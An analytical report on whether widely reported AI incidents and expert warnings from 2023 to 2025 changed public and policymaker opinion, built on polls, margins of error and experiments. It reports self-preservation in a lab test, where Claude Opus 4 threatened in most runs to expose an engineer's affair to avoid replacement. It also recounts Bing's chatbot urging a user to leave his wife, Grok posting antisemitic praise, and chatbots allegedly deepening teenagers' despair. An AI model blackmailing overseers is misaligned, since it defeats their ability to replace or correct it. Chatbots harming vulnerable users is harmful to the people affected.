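# Did widely reported AI incidents shift public and policymaker opinion, 2023–2025?

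## The events of 2023–2025 and how a shift in opinion is measured

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or behaved in a way its makers did not intend, outside a planned demonstration. Between 2023 and 2025 several incidents reached a mass audience. A search engine's chatbot told a journalist it loved him, a faked presidential voice told voters to skip a primary, and two American families blamed chatbots for the suicides of their teenage sons. In the same years scientists and executives signed public warnings, and newspapers reported alarming results from laboratory tests. These events may have made the public more worried about AI and politicians more willing to regulate it. Checking this requires accurate dates, to establish which surveys came before and after each event, and care in interpreting changes in the polls.

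### Incidents

Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023. On the night of 14 February, the columnist Kevin Roose talked with it for two hours. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying the conversation left him "deeply unsettled". The chatbot called itself Sydney, told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose's account, The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), adds that it described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. The story made the front page, and Microsoft capped the length of chats.

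A study of opinion should date an incident from when it was publicised rather than when it happened. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a hostile exchange with a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney that a user in India had posted on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, though Microsoft acknowledged having tested a chatbot of that name in India. Hardly anyone noticed the post for three months.

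In two incidents in January 2024, people used AI tools largely as designed. On Sunday 21 January, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent 9,581 automated calls to likely Democratic voters in New Hampshire. A cloned voice of President Biden told them to save their vote for November, in effect asking them to skip the primary two days later. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer $6 million. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the recording cost him $150. The order also cites an Associated Press report in which Kramer said he had wanted to highlight a need for AI rules. If that was his motive, the calls were themselves an attempt to influence policy.

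On 24 January, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported more than 27 million views in 19 hours, while AFP's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) reported 47 million views of one image before it was removed. The White House press secretary called the images alarming. The robocall and the images came three days apart, so an ordinary before-and-after poll cannot separate their effects.

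Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, then discovered his relationship with a chatbot on the app Character.AI, and she sued in October 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The Tech Justice Law Project, which is on the plaintiffs' side, calls the case the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into despair, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They sued on 26 August 2025, the same day that OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).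 Wide coverage came with the lawsuits, eight months after Setzer's death and four months after Raine's, and it presented the families' side of the case.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Adolf Hitler on 8 July 2025. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates the posts to shortly after an update that relaxed Grok's safety filters. xAI removed posts and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies. Turkey blocked some access and Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

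### Warning statements and laboratory findings

A warning statement is a public declaration of danger by experts or executives that does not report a new event. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded. A poll taken between those dates is therefore probably a "before" reading.

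On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a much shorter text, a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's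 future, so on the organisers' own evidence, much of the concern predated the statement.

The Future of Life Institute issued another public appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 September 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe. The statement has 134,015 signatures.

Laboratory findings are harder to classify. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on its own tests, for its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In 84% of runs the model threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. The testers had designed the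 scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to plead its case by email.

Fortune's story of 23 May, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), mentioned the fictional test in its summary, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have pictured a real engineer. In a follow-up, *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from several developers, stressed that the experiments had involved no real people, and said it knew of no such case in real use. The blackmail was therefore a planned demonstration and falls outside the definition of an incident, though part of the public may well have taken it for one.

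| Event | When it happened | When the public heard | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's "Sydney" conversation | 14 February 2023 | 16 February 2023 | Incident |
| Pause letter | Dated 22 March 2023 | About 29 March 2023 | Warning statement |
| CAIS statement | 30 May 2023 | Same day | Warning statement |
| Fake Biden robocall | 21 January 2024 | 22 January 2024 | Incident |
| Fake Taylor Swift images | 24 January 2024 | Same day | Incident |
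| Death of Sewell Setzer | February 2024 | October 2024 (lawsuit) | Incident |
| Claude Opus 4 blackmail tests | By May 2025 | May 2025 | Laboratory finding |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 8 July 2025 | 8–9 July 2025 | Incident |
| Death of Adam Raine | April 2025 | 26 August 2025 (lawsuit) | Incident |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Dated 22 September 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Warning statement |

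The distinction between statements and incidents matters because the best-known AI event of 2023 was arguably the CAIS statement of 30 May, which involved no AI incident. If opinion shifted that week, people were responding to the authority of the signatories, so the shift would tell us little about how the public responds to accidents. Groups also choose when to release a statement, often because the subject is already in the news, which makes it harder to attribute later changes in opinion to the statement.

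### How many incidents there were

The incidents in the table are a tiny selection of those recorded. Stanford HAI takes its yearly count from the AI Incident Database, an open archive of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The database held fewer than 100 incidents for each year up to 2022, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Totals for past years still change as editors add cases. A separate monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages and found 435 in January 2026 alone.

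Both counts start from published reports, and Stanford HAI warns that the database leans towards English-language media and high-visibility cases. More journalists covering AI will therefore raise the number of recorded incidents even if AI systems fail no more often. A chart of rising incidents beside rising public concern would partly show press attention and its effect on opinion. At nearly one incident a day, 2025 also has no quiet period to use as a baseline for measuring a shift in opinion.

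### What an event could change

The simplest measure of opinion is concern, or how worried people tell pollsters they are about AI. A second is salience, or how much AI matters to them compared with other issues, for instance whether they would name it among the country's main problems or let it sway their vote. A third is support for a particular rule, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes or compulsory safety tests before a model's release. These measures can change independently. Someone can be very worried about AI and still care far more about rents, and the Swift images could plausibly have won support for a deepfake law without making anyone more afraid that AI will cause human extinction.

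Measuring a shift in any of these requires a repeated survey, which puts the same question to comparable samples at different dates. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and still listed a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. They also stress that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that the concept of AI is itself shifting. This shift complicates repeated surveys, because a question can keep the same wording from 2021 to 2025 while what people picture changes from a robot to the chatbot on their phone.

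Polls use two main types of sample. For a probability sample, pollsters such as the Pew Research Center draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. For an opt-in panel, pollsters such as YouGov recruit volunteers and weight their answers to resemble the population. Weighting may miss some differences between volunteers and everyone else, and people who answer online polls for small rewards may well be more comfortable with technology. If that bias stays constant, it largely cancels out in a comparison of two readings from the same panel, so an opt-in panel can show fairly well whether concern is rising or falling even if it measures the level of concern poorly.

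The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that chance in sampling alone would explain, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, it is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

or about 3 percentage points when 1,000 people split evenly. A change between two surveys carries the chance error of both. For independent samples the variances add, so the margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

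*m*(difference) = √( *m*₁² + *m*₂² ).

If two surveys each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the change between them is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 points. A rise of 4 points could therefore be due to chance, even though it exceeds the margin printed under either poll. Readers sometimes require that the two polls' ranges not overlap, which is too strict because it would take a rise of 6 points. This formula does not apply when a pollster surveys the same people again, which usually makes the margin for the change smaller.

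Someone who makes enough comparisons will find false shifts in opinion even if the margins of error are correct. At 95% confidence, about one comparison in twenty will exceed the margin when opinion hasn't changed. With ten events and a dozen questions, a few apparent shifts are likely by chance alone.

### What else was happening

A change larger than the margin of error shows that opinion moved, but not why. YouGov (2023) had asked Britons since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% about 15 months later, around the time of the CAIS statement. If each survey had reached 1,000 people drawn at random, the margins of error would have been about 1.6 and 2.3 points, and the margin for the difference about 2.8, far less than the 10-point rise. But those 15 months also included the release of ChatGPT, the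 Sydney story, the pause letter and extensive press coverage, and two surveys are not enough to separate their effects. AI was the only cause on the list to gain, which is evidence against a general rise in pessimism but doesn't show how much of the change came from the warnings and how much from ChatGPT.

Similar problems affect every event in the table. Dreksler and colleagues found that awareness and use of AI rose steadily as people knowingly used such tools at scale for the first time, and someone whose employer has just introduced a chatbot may worry about their job without having heard of Sydney. News coverage of AI also rises and falls for reasons other than incidents, including product launches and share prices. Party cues may also affect opinion. When politicians take sides on regulating AI, many voters adopt their own party's position, and a poll taken after an incident will pick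 up that effect too.

Existing public attention can also affect which incidents become famous. When the Indian user posted his quarrel with Sydney in November 2022, chatbots were a niche interest. By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT had made them widely discussed, and much the same behaviour became front-page news. Editors decide which malfunctions to feature partly by what they think readers already worry about, so we should expect some rise in concern around a famous incident even if the incident changed nobody's mind.

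## What repeated surveys show, 2021–2026

Most surveys about AI are snapshots, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, but four organisations have series long enough to show a trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) extends a series on general concern about AI that began in 2021. YouGov has asked Americans since April 2023 whether they fear that AI will end the human race, and its British series on the most likely causes of human extinction began earlier. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) presents the latest results of its survey with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good. Rethink Priorities (2025), a research organisation that advises charities and funders, tracks worry about AI in its large Pulse survey.

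| Series | Question | Sample | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | Probability sample of US adults (11,201 in 2023; 5,023 in 2025; 3,488 in 2026) | More concerned: 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
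| YouGov, US | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | Opt-in panel (20,810 adults in April 2023; 1,989 in Nov 2023; about 1,100 adult citizens in each later survey) | Very or somewhat concerned: 46% (April 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 39% (March 2024), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
| YouGov, Britain | Which are the most likely causes of human extinction? (up to three) | Opt-in panel of British adults | Robots or AI: 5% (2016), 7% (Feb 2022), 17% (June 2023) |
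| Gallup | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | US adults in the Gallup Panel | More harm: 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Rethink Priorities | How much do you worry about the impact of AI on your life and society? | US adults (about 5,600 in 2025) | Higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023; almost level from 2024 to 2025 |

### The jump of 2023

In December 2022, 38% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By the first week of August 2023, the share was 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). This 14-point rise is far too large to be sampling error. A change in wording doesn't explain it either. Pew Research Center (2025) notes that the question was worded differently in November 2021, but the wording was the same in December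 2022 and August 2023.

Pew began the December survey twelve days after ChatGPT came out, so the jump covers the months when chatbots became widely known. Of the incidents in the earlier table, only the Sydney conversation falls in this interval. The pause letter and the CAIS statement do too, but both are warnings rather than incidents.

Greater awareness of AI cannot by itself explain the rise in concern. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points between the two surveys, to 33%, but concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. In August, concern was lower among people who had heard a lot (47%) than among those who had heard a little (58%), so people moving from the second group to the first would, if anything, have lowered the national figure. What people heard about AI, or how they interpreted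 it, must have changed.

Since August 2023 the national figure has barely moved. The latest rise, from 50% to 52%, could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 2.2 points for simple random samples of the size Pew used in 2025 and 2026. Yet nearly all the incidents in the earlier table happened in these three years, including the fake Biden robocall, the Taylor Swift images, Grok's antisemitic posts and both lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. The AI Incident Database's yearly count also rose. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that the share who had heard a lot about AI climbed from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. If each well-publicised incident had a lasting effect on concern, the national figure should have kept climbing.

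Pew's question could miss two kinds of change, though. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 and has since become very frightened would give the same answer both times. And because Pew asks the question only once a year, it would not detect a burst of alarm that faded within a few months.

### Age and party

The level national figure hides opposite movements in different age groups. These are the percentages in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited:

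| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but changes of this size over several surveys are unlikely to be noise. Gallup has found the same trend among under-30s. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

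The suicide lawsuits are one possible cause, since they concerned teenagers and the chatbots that young people use. Worry about jobs is another, and the surveys offer more direct evidence for it. In 2024, 61% of under-30s told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and in 2026, 73% did. Gallup recorded a similar rise in a single year, from 62% to 75%. Young people's concern had also already risen from 39% to 47% by June 2025, after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI but before Grok's antisemitic posts and the Raine family's lawsuit, so those two of the best-known incidents cannot explain that part of the increase.

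Republicans and Democrats have also moved in opposite directions. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were, as Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows. Both groups lived through the same incidents, so the incidents alone cannot explain the opposite shifts.

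A more likely reason is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025. Two months later, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats told Pew Research Center they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubt about government regulation as a reversal. Some people's answers about AI may therefore partly reflect their opinion of the administration in charge of regulating it.

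The gap between liberals and conservatives has since widened on the risk that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. That same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

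### Fear that AI will end the human race

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) first asked Americans about AI ending the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The CAIS statement cannot have produced that level of concern, because it came out eight weeks later. The pause letter might have, since it had become news only days before the poll and the preceding question quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

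YouGov ran a second poll a few days later, partly to answer that criticism. It moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction, asked about eight other threats alongside AI, and skipped the question about concern for people who thought extinction by AI was impossible. It also surveyed adult citizens rather than all adults. YouGov again found that 46% were concerned. The match suggests that the order of the questions had not created the first result, although the effects of several changes made at once could have cancelled each other out. AI was the fifth most feared of the nine threats, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each concerned 66%.

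Fear of extinction had fallen to 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November. YouGov (2024) found 39% the following March, and YouGov found 36% in the survey that ended on 3 December 2024. The 10-point fall from April 2023 is well outside the margin of error for the difference, which is a little over 4 points because the first sample was so large. Fear was therefore lower after the CAIS statement, the robocall, the Swift images and the first suicide lawsuit than before any of them.

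YouGov found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in late June (YouGov, 2025). Each survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for the difference is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7 points, which the 6-point rise barely exceeds. Because both figures are rounded, the actual difference between the samples could be anything from 5 to 7 points. On these two surveys alone, the rise might easily have been due to chance.

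The next reading makes that less likely. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey from around 1 April 2026, put concern at 45%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. That is 8 points above March 2025, and the margin of error for the difference is about 5.5 points, so the increase seems to be real. But most of it had appeared by the end of June 2025, before Grok's antisemitic posts and the Raine lawsuit. Anthropic's blackmail tests did make news between the March and June surveys, but so did many other AI stories.

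Answers to YouGov's other questions changed in a similar way. The share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society fell from 42% in March 2024 to 34% that December, then rose to 47% in June 2025 and was 46% in April 2026. The share of workers worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI was 34% or 35% in every reading from July 2023 to June 2025 except December 2024, when it was 28%. Concern was unusually low on so many questions in the December survey that YouGov may simply have drawn a more optimistic sample that month. Some of the later increase would then be a return to normal.

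Support for regulation has risen more clearly. The share of Americans who want AI to be "much more regulated" rose from 34% in December 2024 to 41% in March 2025 and 48% in April 2026. Even without the December survey, the 7-point rise from March 2025 to April 2026 is larger than the margin of error for the difference. The share wanting at least somewhat more regulation grew less, from 68% to 75%, so many of the people who moved to "much more" probably already favoured some increase.

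YouGov's British series also asked about policy. By 2023, 64% of respondents thought the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. Nearly half of the increase since 2016 came before ChatGPT and every event in the earlier table. The share expecting human extinction in their own lifetime did not grow. After a week of new warnings in September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* again reported rising worry.

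### Why Gallup and Rethink Priorities found different trends

Gallup and Rethink Priorities found opposite trends between 2023 and 2025. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Rethink Priorities found more worry in 2025 than in its polls of April and June 2023.

Rethink Priorities measured the change with the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random person from the later survey reports more worry than a random person from the earlier one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means no change. The 2025 survey scored 0.59 against April 2023, 0.57 against June 2023, and 0.51 against July to September 2024. The increase was modest and had nearly stopped by 2025. Because the surveys used separate samples, they cannot show how many individuals changed their answers, so the scores do not support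 Rethink Priorities' interpretation that 57–59% of adults would report more worry than in 2023.

The surveys ask different questions, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good, with "equal amounts of harm and good" as a middle answer. Rethink Priorities asks how much people worry about AI. Someone who starts using a chatbot at work may see its benefits and move to Gallup's middle answer, yet worry more often than in 2023 because AI is now part of their workday. Pew's figures on awareness fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by asking the same people both questions over time.

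In 2026, three measures with different wordings were within a point of their 2023 levels. Pew's was 52% in both years, YouGov's was 45%, compared with 46% in 2023, and Gallup's was back at 39%, compared with 40%. Newer polls suggest concern may have risen since Pew's June survey. YouGov reported in September 2026 that concerns were rising quickly, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

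Polls by advocacy groups are harder to use for trends. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stronger government control of AI, began national polling with a YouGov survey of registered voters in July 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 62% were mostly or somewhat concerned about the growth of AI and about one in five were excited. Pew's figure for concern, from almost the same weeks, was 52%. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer and surveyed all adults, so the 10-point gap is not evidence of a change in opinion.

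In AIPI's poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans agreed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Like YouGov's ideological breakdown for 2023, this suggests that the present divide over extinction is recent. AIPI's single 62% result cannot show a trend in concern itself, which would require asking registered voters the same question again in the same way.

### How much the issue matters to voters

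All these series measure concern or support for regulation. Far fewer people appear to consider AI a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, only around 7% (about 2% of all voters) ranked AI among their top two issues, hardly a larger share than among voters in general. Either many of them do not hold the belief firmly, or they see no way for their vote to affect the outcome. These figures give a legislator little reason to fear losing a seat over AI, even after three years of widely reported incidents. But this is a single measurement, so it cannot show whether AI's importance to voters was rising from an even lower level.

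### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Few studies directly measure changes in policymakers' opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, conducted with identical questions in May and June 2022 and again a year later. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents and obtained 524 complete responses in the first year and 504 in the second.

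The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, an increase about three times the margin of error for the difference. The share rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The Republican increase is much larger than chance would plausibly explain, while the Democratic increase of 9 points only just exceeds its margin of error of about 8.

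Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect any listed outcome by 2050, including jobs, surveillance and democracy. Support for particular policies, such as stronger antitrust rules or a tax on robots, didn't change significantly either. But the design made small changes hard to detect. Every official answered the general question about regulation, but each saw only five of the fifteen policies. This left roughly 170 answers per policy in each year, so even a 10-point change could have been missed. The results therefore only weakly suggest that officials became keener on regulation without changing their minds about the dangers.

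Answers to one broader question suggest that officials' expectations did become more negative. In 2022, 37% of officials thought AI's overall impact up to 2100 would be positive and 35% thought it would be negative. A year later, 22% thought it would be positive and 55% negative. Hatz and colleagues also used this question in an experiment on how information affects answers, and left it out of their main statistical analysis, so this change is weaker evidence than the rise in support for regulation.

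The timing matches Pew's jump in public concern and presents the same difficulty, because ChatGPT, Sydney and the pause letter all came between the two surveys, and CAIS published its statement during the second. Each survey also used a separate sample, so the results do not show that any particular official changed their mind. Nor do they extend to state legislators or members of Congress. 57% of the officials thought their own government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so many of those who agreed that the government should regulate AI were probably endorsing rules they expected someone else to write.

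## Tests around single events, and experiments

### Before and after the CAIS statement

Annual polls cannot isolate the effect of one event, but two surveys come close to doing so for the CAIS statement. In mid-April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on them or on society. It put the same question to a separate sample of 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, three days after the statement came out. Both samples came from Prolific, an opt-in panel.

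| Worry in daily life | April 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| More than that | 8% | 8% |

The share of respondents who worried at most a little fell from 71% in April to 68% in June. Rethink Priorities estimated the probability of superiority, a measure it also used for its later Pulse surveys, at 52%. In random pairs of one respondent from each survey, the June respondent is more worried about 36% of the time, the April respondent is more worried about 32% of the time, and the two give the same answer in the other 32%. Adding half of the ties to the 36% gives 52%. The uncertainty range includes no change and a slight fall in worry.

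So the best-known warning of 2023 had at most a small immediate effect on everyday worry. Three days may have been too short for the news to spread, and the results don't show how many people had heard of the statement before the poll. The April survey also came after the pause letter, so it can't be used to measure that letter's effect. Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. If the two measures move together, little of that rise happened between mid-April and early June.

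When Rethink Priorities showed people the statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Many people must therefore have agreed while hardly worrying about AI themselves. Someone can want governments to prepare for pandemics while rarely thinking about them, and agreeing with a sentence in a survey takes little effort. In the April survey, only 4% had picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war.

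YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could mean that people thought extinction was likely, thought it would be terrible if it happened, or felt anxious about it. To measure anxiety separately, Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry and found much less of it.

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers in a follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Among those who disagreed, 36% wrote that other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. A serious incident might lead people who think AI is not yet dangerous to reconsider, but a signed warning gives them little reason to, since it doesn't describe anything AI has done.

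### Support for a pause after the pause letter

In YouGov's first poll, taken within days of the pause letter, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in some AI development. The question quoted fears from the letter and gave no opposing view, so in its second poll, on 7–11 April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 respondents one of three versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
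|---|---|---|
| First poll, quoting the letter | 69% | 13% |
| Second poll, same wording | 61% | 19% |
| Second poll, no mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Second poll, quoting the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the margin of error for the difference between any two is about 7.5 points, and the test could have missed a moderate effect. It does rule out the letter's rhetoric as the source of most of the support, since 57% favoured a pause without being told about the letter.

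The larger change was between the two polls. Support on identical wording fell 8 points in about a week, more than the roughly 5-point margin of error for that comparison. Enthusiasm may have faded as the letter dropped out of the news, but the second poll's different question order and sample could also have lowered the figure. Later in April, Rethink Priorities found still lower support, with 51% in favor and 25% opposed. Its poll mentioned other technology leaders' objections, offered a neutral option and used a different panel, so the result doesn't show whether support was fading.

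### Experiments with headlines and arguments

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey of Swiss residents in 2022 and 2023, found that people had become less willing to accept AI and wanted more human control over it. The researchers thought that news stories about chatbots' errors and biases had probably contributed, but they did not test this.

A survey experiment can test whether reading about AI changes opinion, because participants are randomly assigned what to read and other news reaches all the groups alike. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first ran on 1 February 2024, eight days after the fake Taylor Swift images spread. An ordinary poll that week would have picked up any alarm about the images, but in the experiment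 it would have raised the answers in every group without changing the differences between them.

Hoes and Gilardi showed participants in three groups five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing style.

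The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, a smaller share of the range. That increase was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, having registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

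The experiments mainly tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The results showed no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after correction and did not recur in the third. All groups in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

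Hoes and Gilardi report no later round of questions, so we don't know how long these effects lasted. Participants saw five alarming headlines in a row and then immediately answered questions about AI, which should produce a bigger response than one story in a day's news. The catastrophic headlines described a general danger, so the experiments don't measure the effect of a report of one real incident.

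A much longer exposure also left most people's estimates of AI risk largely unchanged. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, spoke at Harvard about his book on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after about an hour of talk, moderated conversation and audience questions. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but 61% chose the same range of probabilities both times.

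The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. We would expect this pattern if new information mattered more than repetition, but the groups are tiny. The audience had also chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares asked the second set of questions straight after the event, so again nobody knows whether the change lasted.

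### What people search for

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to look for signs that people were taking an active interest in warnings about AI, beyond accepting them. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose amid heavy press coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that expert warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI.

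This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that an incident had an effect that a warning did not, but the measure is rough. Google's figures show searches relative to the busiest point in the chart, so a large spike can make everything before it look close to zero. Searches come from students and journalists as well as worried parents, and they don't show whether the person wants more regulation or less. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting engagement. They are also arguing for a campaign strategy built on familiar harms, and the search data support that strategy.

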